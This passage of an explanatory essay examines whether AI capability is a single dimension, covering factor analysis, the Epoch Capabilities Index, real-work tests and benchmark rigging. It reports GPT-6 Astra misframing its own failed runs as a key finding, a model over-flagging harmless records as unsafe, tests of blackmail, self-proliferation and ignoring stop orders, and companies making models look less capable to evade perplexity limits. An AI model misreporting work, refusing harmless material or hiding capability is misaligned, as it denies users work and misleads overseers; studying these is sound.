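|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 70 | −20 |
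| D | 80 | 60 | 70 | 20 |

The two tests have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8. In this case the first component amounts to the average of the two scores and the second to the difference between them. The first accounts for 90% of the variance. More generally, if every pair among $k$ tests has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

Even with five unrelated tests, the first principal component would account for 20% of the variance, so its share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests.

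The first component leaves out something important here, even though it explains 90% of the variance. The average separates A from B, and both from the two leaders, C and D, but C and D tie. A buyer who needs a coding agent should choose C, and only the second component distinguishes it from D.

Factor analysis, a related method, assumes that hidden variables called factors produce whatever the tests have in common, and that the rest of each score is specific to the test or due to chance. A test's loading is how closely its scores follow a factor. If one factor accounts for much of the variation across many tests, researchers call it a general factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for human abilities in 1904, because people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component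 typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test scores.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the idea of a single ability. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average wouldn't work, because different models have taken different benchmarks, and 50% on a hard benchmark is a better result than 50% on an easy one. The ECI instead uses item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sit different papers.

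Each model has a capability $C_m$, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them with a logistic curve:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, but worse at separating those far above or below it, which all score close to 100% or 0%.

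Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone. Models tested on two benchmarks show which is harder, so Epoch AI can compare a model tested only on the first with one tested only on the second. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify for a published ECI, which comes with a range of plausible values.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. If someone added 10 to every capability and every difficulty, the expected scores would stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between the two. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes would also leave the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale is arbitrary, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, but when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded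 roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the highest score so far, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the other top model, though neither model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. In October, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

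Small gaps between scores mean little, because a model's score can change even when the model hasn't. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164 instead of 166, probably because Epoch AI updates its data periodically.

The ECI would rank models in a single order even if they had several unrelated abilities, because its formula gives each model only one ability score. Evidence for a single dimension therefore has to come from how well the formula fits the data and from the correlations between benchmarks.

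### Evidence that scores move together

Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. This small difference suggests that scores don't move together only because the tests cover similar material. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so individual correlations are rough.

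*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger sample of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so the factor accounts for at least 58% of the variance in each.

A general factor should also help predict results on new tasks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Its method chose 16 questions for a new model and used the answers to predict the model's scores on 112 other tasks, with an average error of less than seven percentage points. Such accuracy would be impossible if each task needed a separate ability. But the method used a general ability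 plus several others, and it predicted better than a method that used only one. The main analysis also left out reasoning models.

### Claudiness

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI looked for further abilities in the data behind its own index. The first component of the scores accounts for about half the variance and gives every benchmark a positive weight. The second gives positive weights to benchmarks on which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to visual tests and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

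The second component was only just larger than the components found in random data of the same shape, so it could be partly noise. But Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from those of similar models, which may make benchmarks look more alike than they are and hide weaker components.

More recent models differ in a similar way. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index. Astra set a record of 170 on a version of the index that uses only mathematics benchmarks, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering version. These two models are like C and D in the invented table, and a company choosing a coding agent by the overall score would pick Astra, even though it scored lower on software engineering.

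Epoch AI's essay describes two possible reasons for a strong first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

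Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. A better test would use a task that no developer had trained for and check whether scores on it followed the general factor. Outsiders can't easily find such a task, because they don't know what the training data contained.

In the deep world, a high rank is good evidence that a system will do well at almost any new task, while in the contingent world it is good evidence only for the kinds of task that developers have chosen to work on.

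### Models from different years

Benchmark scores could correlate because newer models tend to be better at everything, as Epoch AI points out about its own correlations. Similarly, among children aged three to twelve, taller children know more words because they tend to be older, and the link would be far weaker among children of the same age. Epoch AI's results for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would put those two in the same order.

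Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. He began with 19 models that all had scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model was above or below the line. These differences had an average correlation of 0.71 between benchmarks, and the first component still accounted for 77% of their variance. Models that were good for their date on one benchmark therefore tended to be good for their date on the others, so improvement over time explains only part of the general factor.

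Krakauer also found a large first component among models of similar age. It accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Chance alone can produce a large first component with so few models, and when he shuffled the scores, its share reached about 58% in one out of twenty shuffles. Both observed shares are well above 58%, so they support a general factor among models of similar age.

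Krakauer interprets the drop from 92% to 77% as a sign that developers had begun to specialise, but there are at least two other explanations. The first period was about twice as long as the second, which gave general improvement more time to raise the correlations. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, so models had less room to differ on the easier benchmarks. A group of four later models had an even lower share, 64% on four benchmarks, but four models are too few for a reliable comparison. Krakauer's checks did not confirm a second factor in any period he could test.

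He also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. When he subtracted the first component from the five benchmark scores, seven of the ten correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. But much of this follows from the subtraction itself. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in a component, subtracting it leaves each model with remainders that sum to roughly zero. If the remainders have similar spreads, their correlations must average about −0.25, even without any trade-off.

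Competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and coding (0.53). This suggests two weaker groups of abilities beneath the general one.

### Size, tuning and the structure of a leaderboard

Models also differ in size. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined this with more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the same collection Sha and Zhao used to test the effect of weights. The paper used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify several possible structures in advance and compare how well each fits the data.

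In the table below, misfit is the gap between the correlations a structure implies and the real ones, so lower is better. AUROC, also used to test ADeLe, measures how well the structure predicts answers that weren't used to fit it, so higher is better.

| Structure | Abilities behind each answer | Misfit | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
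| One factor | One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchy | One per benchmark, each partly due to a general ability | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | One per benchmark, related to one another | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general ability plus an unrelated one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the specific abilities are related | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, which has low misfit and predicts new answers well. The correlated bifactor structure has the lowest misfit but predicts new answers much less well, probably because it is flexible enough to fit accidental patterns. A single factor is a fair approximation but does slightly worse than the bifactor structure on both measures.

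None of the six structures fully explained why some questions had related answers. Flexible structures also fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random. Benchmarks with different names may therefore share a question format or a kind of reasoning. This overlap could strengthen a general factor even if the factor doesn't cover a wider range of abilities.

On this leaderboard, the general factor rose steeply and consistently with a model's number of parameters. Of the six specific abilities, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, rose much with size. The scores therefore move together partly because the leaderboard includes both small and large models, so a single number is less informative about models of similar size.

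Hardy and colleagues also broke down the variation in scores by source. Benchmark difficulty accounted for the largest share, 43%, but it raises or lowers every model's scores and needn't affect the ranking. The model's contributor accounted for about 9%, more than its architecture (4%) or type of tuning (2%). The contributor effect probably reflects choices about data and training that the leaderboard doesn't record.

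Ranking the models by the general factor and by the average score gave orders with a correlation of 0.86. But only one model from the top 1% of the leaderboard stayed there, although about 90% remained in the top 10%. The paper attributes these changes to noise in the leaderboard. Another possible reason is that an average rewards a model for being unusually good at one benchmark, while the general factor leaves such strengths out. Either way, the single dimension is least dependable for ranking the top models, which is where people are most likely to use it.

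### Adding people to the scale

All these analyses compare AI models only with one another. A single capability score cannot also account for how people do on the same tests. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

A four-axis version of the ECI, built in the summer of 2026, was an attempt to solve this problem. It includes nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, and gives every person or model four ability scores instead of one. Each benchmark has its own weight for each ability. The researchers based each axis's name on the benchmarks that depended on it most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers older question-answering tests.

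The best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge but below human experts on fluid intelligence. The four-axis version also predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a one-axis version did. Some of this improvement presumably comes from the human scores, which a single axis fits badly, so the result doesn't show that AI models alone need four axes.

The four axes are also less certain than the single one. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people on every axis and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The legacy axis is especially uncertain because nobody had run its main benchmarks on the newest models.

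Haznitrama and colleagues also went beyond standard benchmarks by giving ten models three adapted psychological tests. The overall results correlated strongly with general capability, at 0.86. But one test, which uses pictures to measure abstract reasoning, correlated at only 0.09 with the average of the standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to rule out a true correlation as high as 0.6, so this result is a reason to test more unusual tasks but doesn't prove that a separate ability exists.

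### Safety and control

The general factor comes from tests of what models can do. A profile may also include properties such as controllability, and researchers have to test separately whether these correlate with that factor. *Safetywashing* (2024) computes each model's capability score from the first principal component of a set of capability benchmarks, then correlates that score with the results of a safety benchmark. If the correlation is high, a better safety score may just reflect a more capable model.

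Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, carried out a similar analysis on models released in 2024 and 2025. They measured capability by combining two tests of knowledge, then correlated it with three kinds of behaviour. They later repeated two of the comparisons with a larger group of about 40 models:

| Behaviour | Correlation with capability, 20 or 21 models | Larger group |
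|---|---|---|
| Completing retail tasks | 0.60 | Not measured |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | 0.08 | 0.34 |

More capable models tend to do better at tasks, but they are not consistently safer. The safety correlations are uncertain because the changes in the larger group could be due to chance. Still, if a composite averaged the models' ranks for capability and for avoiding blackmail, its correlation with either ranking would be only 0.53 using the first correlation between them, or 0.65 using the second. A composite of capability and retail task ranks would have a correlation of 0.89 with either.

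Safety may not be a single dimension. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three safety benchmarks and found that the models' ranking differed between benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, where it labelled 96% of them unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. The median correlation between the benchmarks was only 0.22, and the researchers found no common safety factor, although 18 models are too few to rule one out.

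Their results also show that a small sample can mislead. Two of the safety scores appeared to trade off against each other across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. Krakauer's comparison of two periods also relied on groups of seven.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models choose to use dangerous capabilities. It found that this tendency was largely unrelated to general capability, as measured by people's preferences between chatbots' answers. The tendency also varied by subject and was consistently higher in cybersecurity and self-proliferation.

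These studies measure harmful behaviour, which isn't the same as controllability. An agent might never blackmail anyone and still ignore an order to stop. *AI Cartography* offers some evidence about one kind of control, instruction-following. The ability specific to its instruction-following benchmark hardly changed with a model's size but depended strongly on how developers had tuned the model. Making a model larger would therefore raise its general capability without necessarily making it follow instructions much better than that capability would predict. Some of the tuning that affected this ability was also associated with lower scores on the ability specific to a test of informal reasoning.

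There is even less evidence on interpretability, because the existing benchmarks mostly rank methods of analysis rather than AI systems. To find out whether either property lies on the same dimension as capability, researchers would need to run the same shutdown, steering and interpretability tests on dozens of models of similar age and size, and include the results in the factor analysis.

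## Whether a higher rank predicts better performance elsewhere

A ranking has predictive validity if the systems near the top also do better on a measure that wasn't used to build the ranking. For example, a driving test has predictive validity if people who make fewer mistakes on it go on to have fewer accidents. Checking this requires accident records as well as test results.

The general factor in benchmark scores makes it likely that a high-ranked model will do well on another benchmark. It is weaker evidence about tasks unlike benchmarks, such as a week's work in an office. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so ranking models by release date would also predict a good deal. A fair test would compare the index with that ranking, and the index is worth computing only if it predicts better.

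### Forecasts from the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the ECI. They estimated capability scores for about 200 models from about 40 benchmarks. This ranked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro near the top, which matched their experience of using the models. But they already had a view of which models were good, so this wasn't a forecast. They also simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress, and the method reliably detected it within two to three months. This is evidence that the method would work if real scores behave like the simulated ones.

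The link with METR's time horizons allows a real forecast. When the ECI launched in 2025, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. For two models with scores $C_1$ and $C_2$ and horizons $h_1$ and $h_2$, this means

$$\frac{h_2}{h_1} \approx 2^{(C_2 - C_1)/5}$$

GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. By the rule of thumb, GPT-6 Astra, at 166, should have a horizon about nine times as long, or 21 hours. Its reported horizon is about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. The rule predicted about three doublings and there were about four, which is a respectable result for a rule of thumb.

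A forecast based on release dates did just as well, though. GPT-6 Astra appeared about 13 months after GPT-5, and if time horizons double every four months, as METR thought possible in 2025, the forecast is 22 hours. One model isn't enough to show which method is better. A stronger test would be to compare many pairs of models released at about the same time and count how often the one with the higher ECI also has the longer horizon.

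The evidence is better for predictions from one set of benchmark questions to another, where Krumdick and colleagues' method and ADeLe both did fairly well. But both methods describe a model or a question with several numbers, so their success doesn't show that a single ranking would predict as well.

A low rank can also mislead. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. A laboratory choosing a model for one kind of chemistry could miss the best one if it considered only the top ten.

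### Separating ability from size

Some of a ranking's predictive power may come from the size of the models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* compares three statistical models of benchmark scores and argues that two of them fail to separate a language model's size from its ability.

Latent factor models, which underlie factor analysis, account for measurement error but not for the number of parameters in each AI system. Parameter count affects scores so strongly that the main "ability" these models find is largely a proxy for it. Psychologists don't have this problem when they use the same method on human tests, because people have no equivalent of a parameter count.

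Observational scaling laws use principal component analysis to reduce a model's scores to a few estimates of ability, then use those estimates to predict its performance on another task. The largest component mostly reflects model size. The method doesn't account for measurement error, so wrong answers in a benchmark's key, for example, can distort the ability estimates and make predictions for other tasks less accurate.

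The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which model size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, which also contain measurement error. On results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, it predicted benchmarks outside the fitted sample more accurately than observational scaling laws. It also did better than latent factor models on measures of fit that penalise complexity, though fitting known scores is less impressive than predicting new ones.

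This approach is hard to apply to the systems currently ranked highest because it requires parameter counts, which the leading companies mostly keep secret.

### Testing the ranking against real work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the method, which is to pick tasks that people do regularly, see how well AI does them, and repeat the test as models improve. In February 2026 the researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own job, and the AI failed every task.

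In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded the experiment in October to tasks such as coding, data analysis, graphic design and planning research. They judged the work against Epoch AI's standards for its employees. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the rubric items, and 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

A score of 65% is still a failure, because an editor would reject or revise the work. It also doesn't mean that automation is 65% complete, since the missing items may be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from, but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Hong and colleagues had removed a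 simpler charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

Hong repeated the exercise with newer models in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so using a model to grade the tasks would probably have hidden some of these faults.

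The table combines the October and November results with each model's ECI. The scores for the two older models come from Lee:

| Model | ECI | Share of work rubric met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 174 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |

The two November models roughly tie on the index, but their work scores differ by 17 points. GPT-6.2 Astra also did no better on the work than its predecessor did in October, despite a higher ECI. Part of the rise in ECI may be due to a new method, since the index switched to a Bayesian model on 4 November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Differences between the two rounds of grading could also have affected the work scores. The gap between the two November models is stronger evidence because both comparisons date from the same month.

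One study like this can show that models with nearly equal ECI scores sometimes differ greatly in useful work, but it can't show how often this happens or that Fable 5.2 is the better worker in general. The tasks come from one small research organisation, whose staff have particular tastes in charts and research plans. Six models are also too few to estimate precisely how well the ECI predicts the work scores. With six, the correlation between the two rankings would have to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

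Another test of professional work, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), put the same two models in a different order. It used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Its predecessor had also trailed Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's software engineering index while leading on the overall one. The narrower index therefore predicted this weakness better than the overall rank did, though one case is not much evidence.

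Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable and left out others, such as government and real estate, so their overall ranking measures something different from Epoch AI's. Performance on freelance work is another outcome a ranking might predict. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Remote Labor Index measures the share of projects, from architecture to audio, where human judges consider an agent's work at least as good as a paid professional's.

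### Why prediction is harder near the top

An index can predict well across all models and still fail to separate the leaders. Height works the same way in basketball: it helps a great deal in the general population, but it is a poor guide to which of two professional players is better, because nearly all professionals are tall. If $r$ is the correlation across all models and $u$ is the spread of scores among the leaders divided by the spread among all models, the correlation among the leaders is

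$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

provided that the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere. Suppose an index has a correlation of 0.9 with the quality of office work across all models, and the leaders' scores are one fifth as spread out. Among the leaders, the correlation would be only 0.38.

An index can therefore predict job performance well overall even if two leading models differ by 17 points. A buyer could reasonably use the index to rule out a model 30 points behind, then test the remaining candidates on the job itself.

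### What has the rank: a model or a configuration

Even an accurate ranking may not apply to the agent that a buyer ends up using. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, studied how much depends on choices that users make. Their agents had to find and run specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images or to predict how RNA folds. They varied five settings:

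- Information ranged from the bare task to a full recipe for solving it.
- The language model was one of three sizes of Qwen3.5.
- Reasoning was absent, discarded after each step, or kept throughout.
- The time budget was 5, 10 or 20 minutes.
- Instructions to check the answer ranged from none to an order not to submit without convincing evidence.

There are 432 combinations, and Wiedmann and colleagues ran each five times on each of four tasks, for 8,640 runs. On three tasks, the specialist was better than the language model alone, so they scored an agent by how much of the gap it closed:

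$$G = \frac{S - B}{R - B}$$

Here $S$ is the agent's score, $B$ is the language model's score without the specialist and $R$ is the specialist's own score. An agent that matches the specialist gets 1. The effect of a setting is the difference between its best and worst average $G$, divided by the typical spread between repeated runs of the same configuration:

| Setting | Identifying promoters in DNA | Estimating redshift | Folding RNA |
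|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Language model | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Time budget | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Instructions to check | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information mattered most on every task. On redshift, changing it had more than eight times the effect of changing the model. These ratios depend on the range the researchers chose for each setting. A full recipe helps a great deal, and all three models came from one family, so a choice between a very old model and a current one might have mattered more.

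The settings also interact. More time raised the large model's scores but lowered the small and medium models' scores, perhaps because the weaker models spent it pursuing a bad approach until they had something to submit. A comparison at five minutes would show a smaller advantage for the large model than one at 20 minutes. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, time became the most important setting, ahead of information. Sonnet 5 made about a fifth as many tool-call errors as the largest Qwen model, yet it closed less of the gap overall. Because Sonnet 5 was so sensitive to time, a longer limit might have changed that result.

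On the fourth task, a set of astronomy questions, the language model answered 96.7% correctly by itself and the specialist answered 67.1%. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%. Predicting the agents' performance from the language model's own score would have overestimated it by 28 points.

A single run of the right configuration can mislead too. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Even among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained only 46% of the variation in scores. By the formula for the reliability of averaged ratings, averaging five runs raises reliability from 0.46 to about 0.81, which is consistent with Wiedmann and colleagues' recommendation of about five runs.

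They conclude that researchers should evaluate agents as configurable systems. A published rank is therefore most useful to a buyer when the test resembled the intended use, including how much the agent was told and how long it had. Their four tasks are too few to show which settings matter most for other work.

### When developers aim at the ranking

A ranking can also become a worse predictor of performance elsewhere once people rely on it. At first, developing a more capable model may be the easiest way to score higher. Once customers choose models by rank, developers have a reason to look for easier ways to raise their scores. Training a model on a benchmark's questions, for example, raises its score but may not improve its performance elsewhere.

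Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. They assumed that training on a task produces a perfect score on it and changes no other score. They used results from two benchmarks, MMLU (22 models on 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (4,507 models on 24 tasks).

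Whether a higher rank predicts better performance elsewhere depends on how the leaderboard combines task scores. If it uses a plain average, a developer gains the most by working on the tasks with the most room for improvement. Suppose a model averages 70% on 20 tasks and the leader averages 75%. The model needs 100 more percentage points in total to catch up. If it scores 40% on two of the tasks, perfect scores on those two would add 120 points and put it first, with no improvement on the other 18.

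Mean win rate instead averages, across tasks, the share of other models that a model equals or beats, so a big jump in accuracy counts no more than a small one that passes the same rivals. If the model already beats three quarters of its rivals on those two hard tasks, a perfect score can raise its win rate on each by only about 25 percentage points.

| Method | MMLU: tasks a typical model needs | BBH: tasks a typical model needs | MMLU: models that need five or fewer | BBH: models that need five or fewer |
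|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 | 14% | 0.98% |
| Median score | 23 | 12 | 9% | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 | 5% | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 | 5% | 0.49% |

Mean win rate is by far the hardest to rig for a typical model. But a typical model on BBH is far from first place, so its developer has little reason to cheat. The last two columns are more relevant to models with a real chance of coming first. On MMLU, 5% of 22 models is one model, presumably the leader, since it needs no training. Pairwise majority protects first place as well as mean win rate does on MMLU, and slightly better on BBH.

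Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of tasks is NP-hard under mean win rate, assuming no ties, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. This offers little protection in practice, because they found exact answers for both leaderboards with ordinary optimisation software, and a developer could do the same.

Although win rates resist rigging, they depend, as Borda counts do, on which other models are on the leaderboard, and small changes in scores can alter them considerably. HELM's developers originally used mean win rate, but for these reasons they chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.

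The calculation exaggerates how much cheating can achieve, because leaked questions may raise a score only partly and may harm performance on other tasks. It also leaves out methods that no aggregation rule can prevent, such as training on tasks similar to the test without using any of its questions, or testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similar selective reporting distorted comparisons on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The best defence is probably to keep checking the ranking against new outcomes that developers couldn't have prepared for.

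### Perplexity as a limit on capability

The incentives would be stronger if a score determined what a company was allowed to build. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the limits would change over time and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

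Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$ to the $N$ words that actually come next, its perplexity is

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

For example, if a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity is better. Models predict tokens, which may be parts of words, so a fair comparison has to use the same text and correct for the different ways models divide it.

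Perplexity has some advantages as a measure. It needs no human graders, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as a set of exam questions. It also improves smoothly as developers increase a model's size, data and computing power in the right proportions, so a company could predict when it would reach a limit.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

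Reinforcement learning can teach a model to use tools and complete long tasks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company near the limit could therefore stop improving its model's predictions and put more effort into reinforcement learning, making the model more capable without changing its perplexity. Companies cheat on a leaderboard to make a model look more capable, but here they would want it to look less capable, and making a model worse at predicting text is much easier than making it better. Perplexity also wouldn't reflect the extra information, time and tools that changed the results so much in Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment.

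Defenders of the proposal could reply that an imperfect limit that companies can agree on is better than none, and that they could add other tests later. Whether it is better than none depends on how well perplexity predicts the abilities the limit is meant to control. Almost any measure of progress would correlate strongly with those abilities across many generations of models, so a correlation of that kind wouldn't be enough. The limit would apply to a few leading models with similar scores, where prediction is hardest. If two of them had the same perplexity but only one could carry out a cyberattack unaided, the limit would treat them alike.
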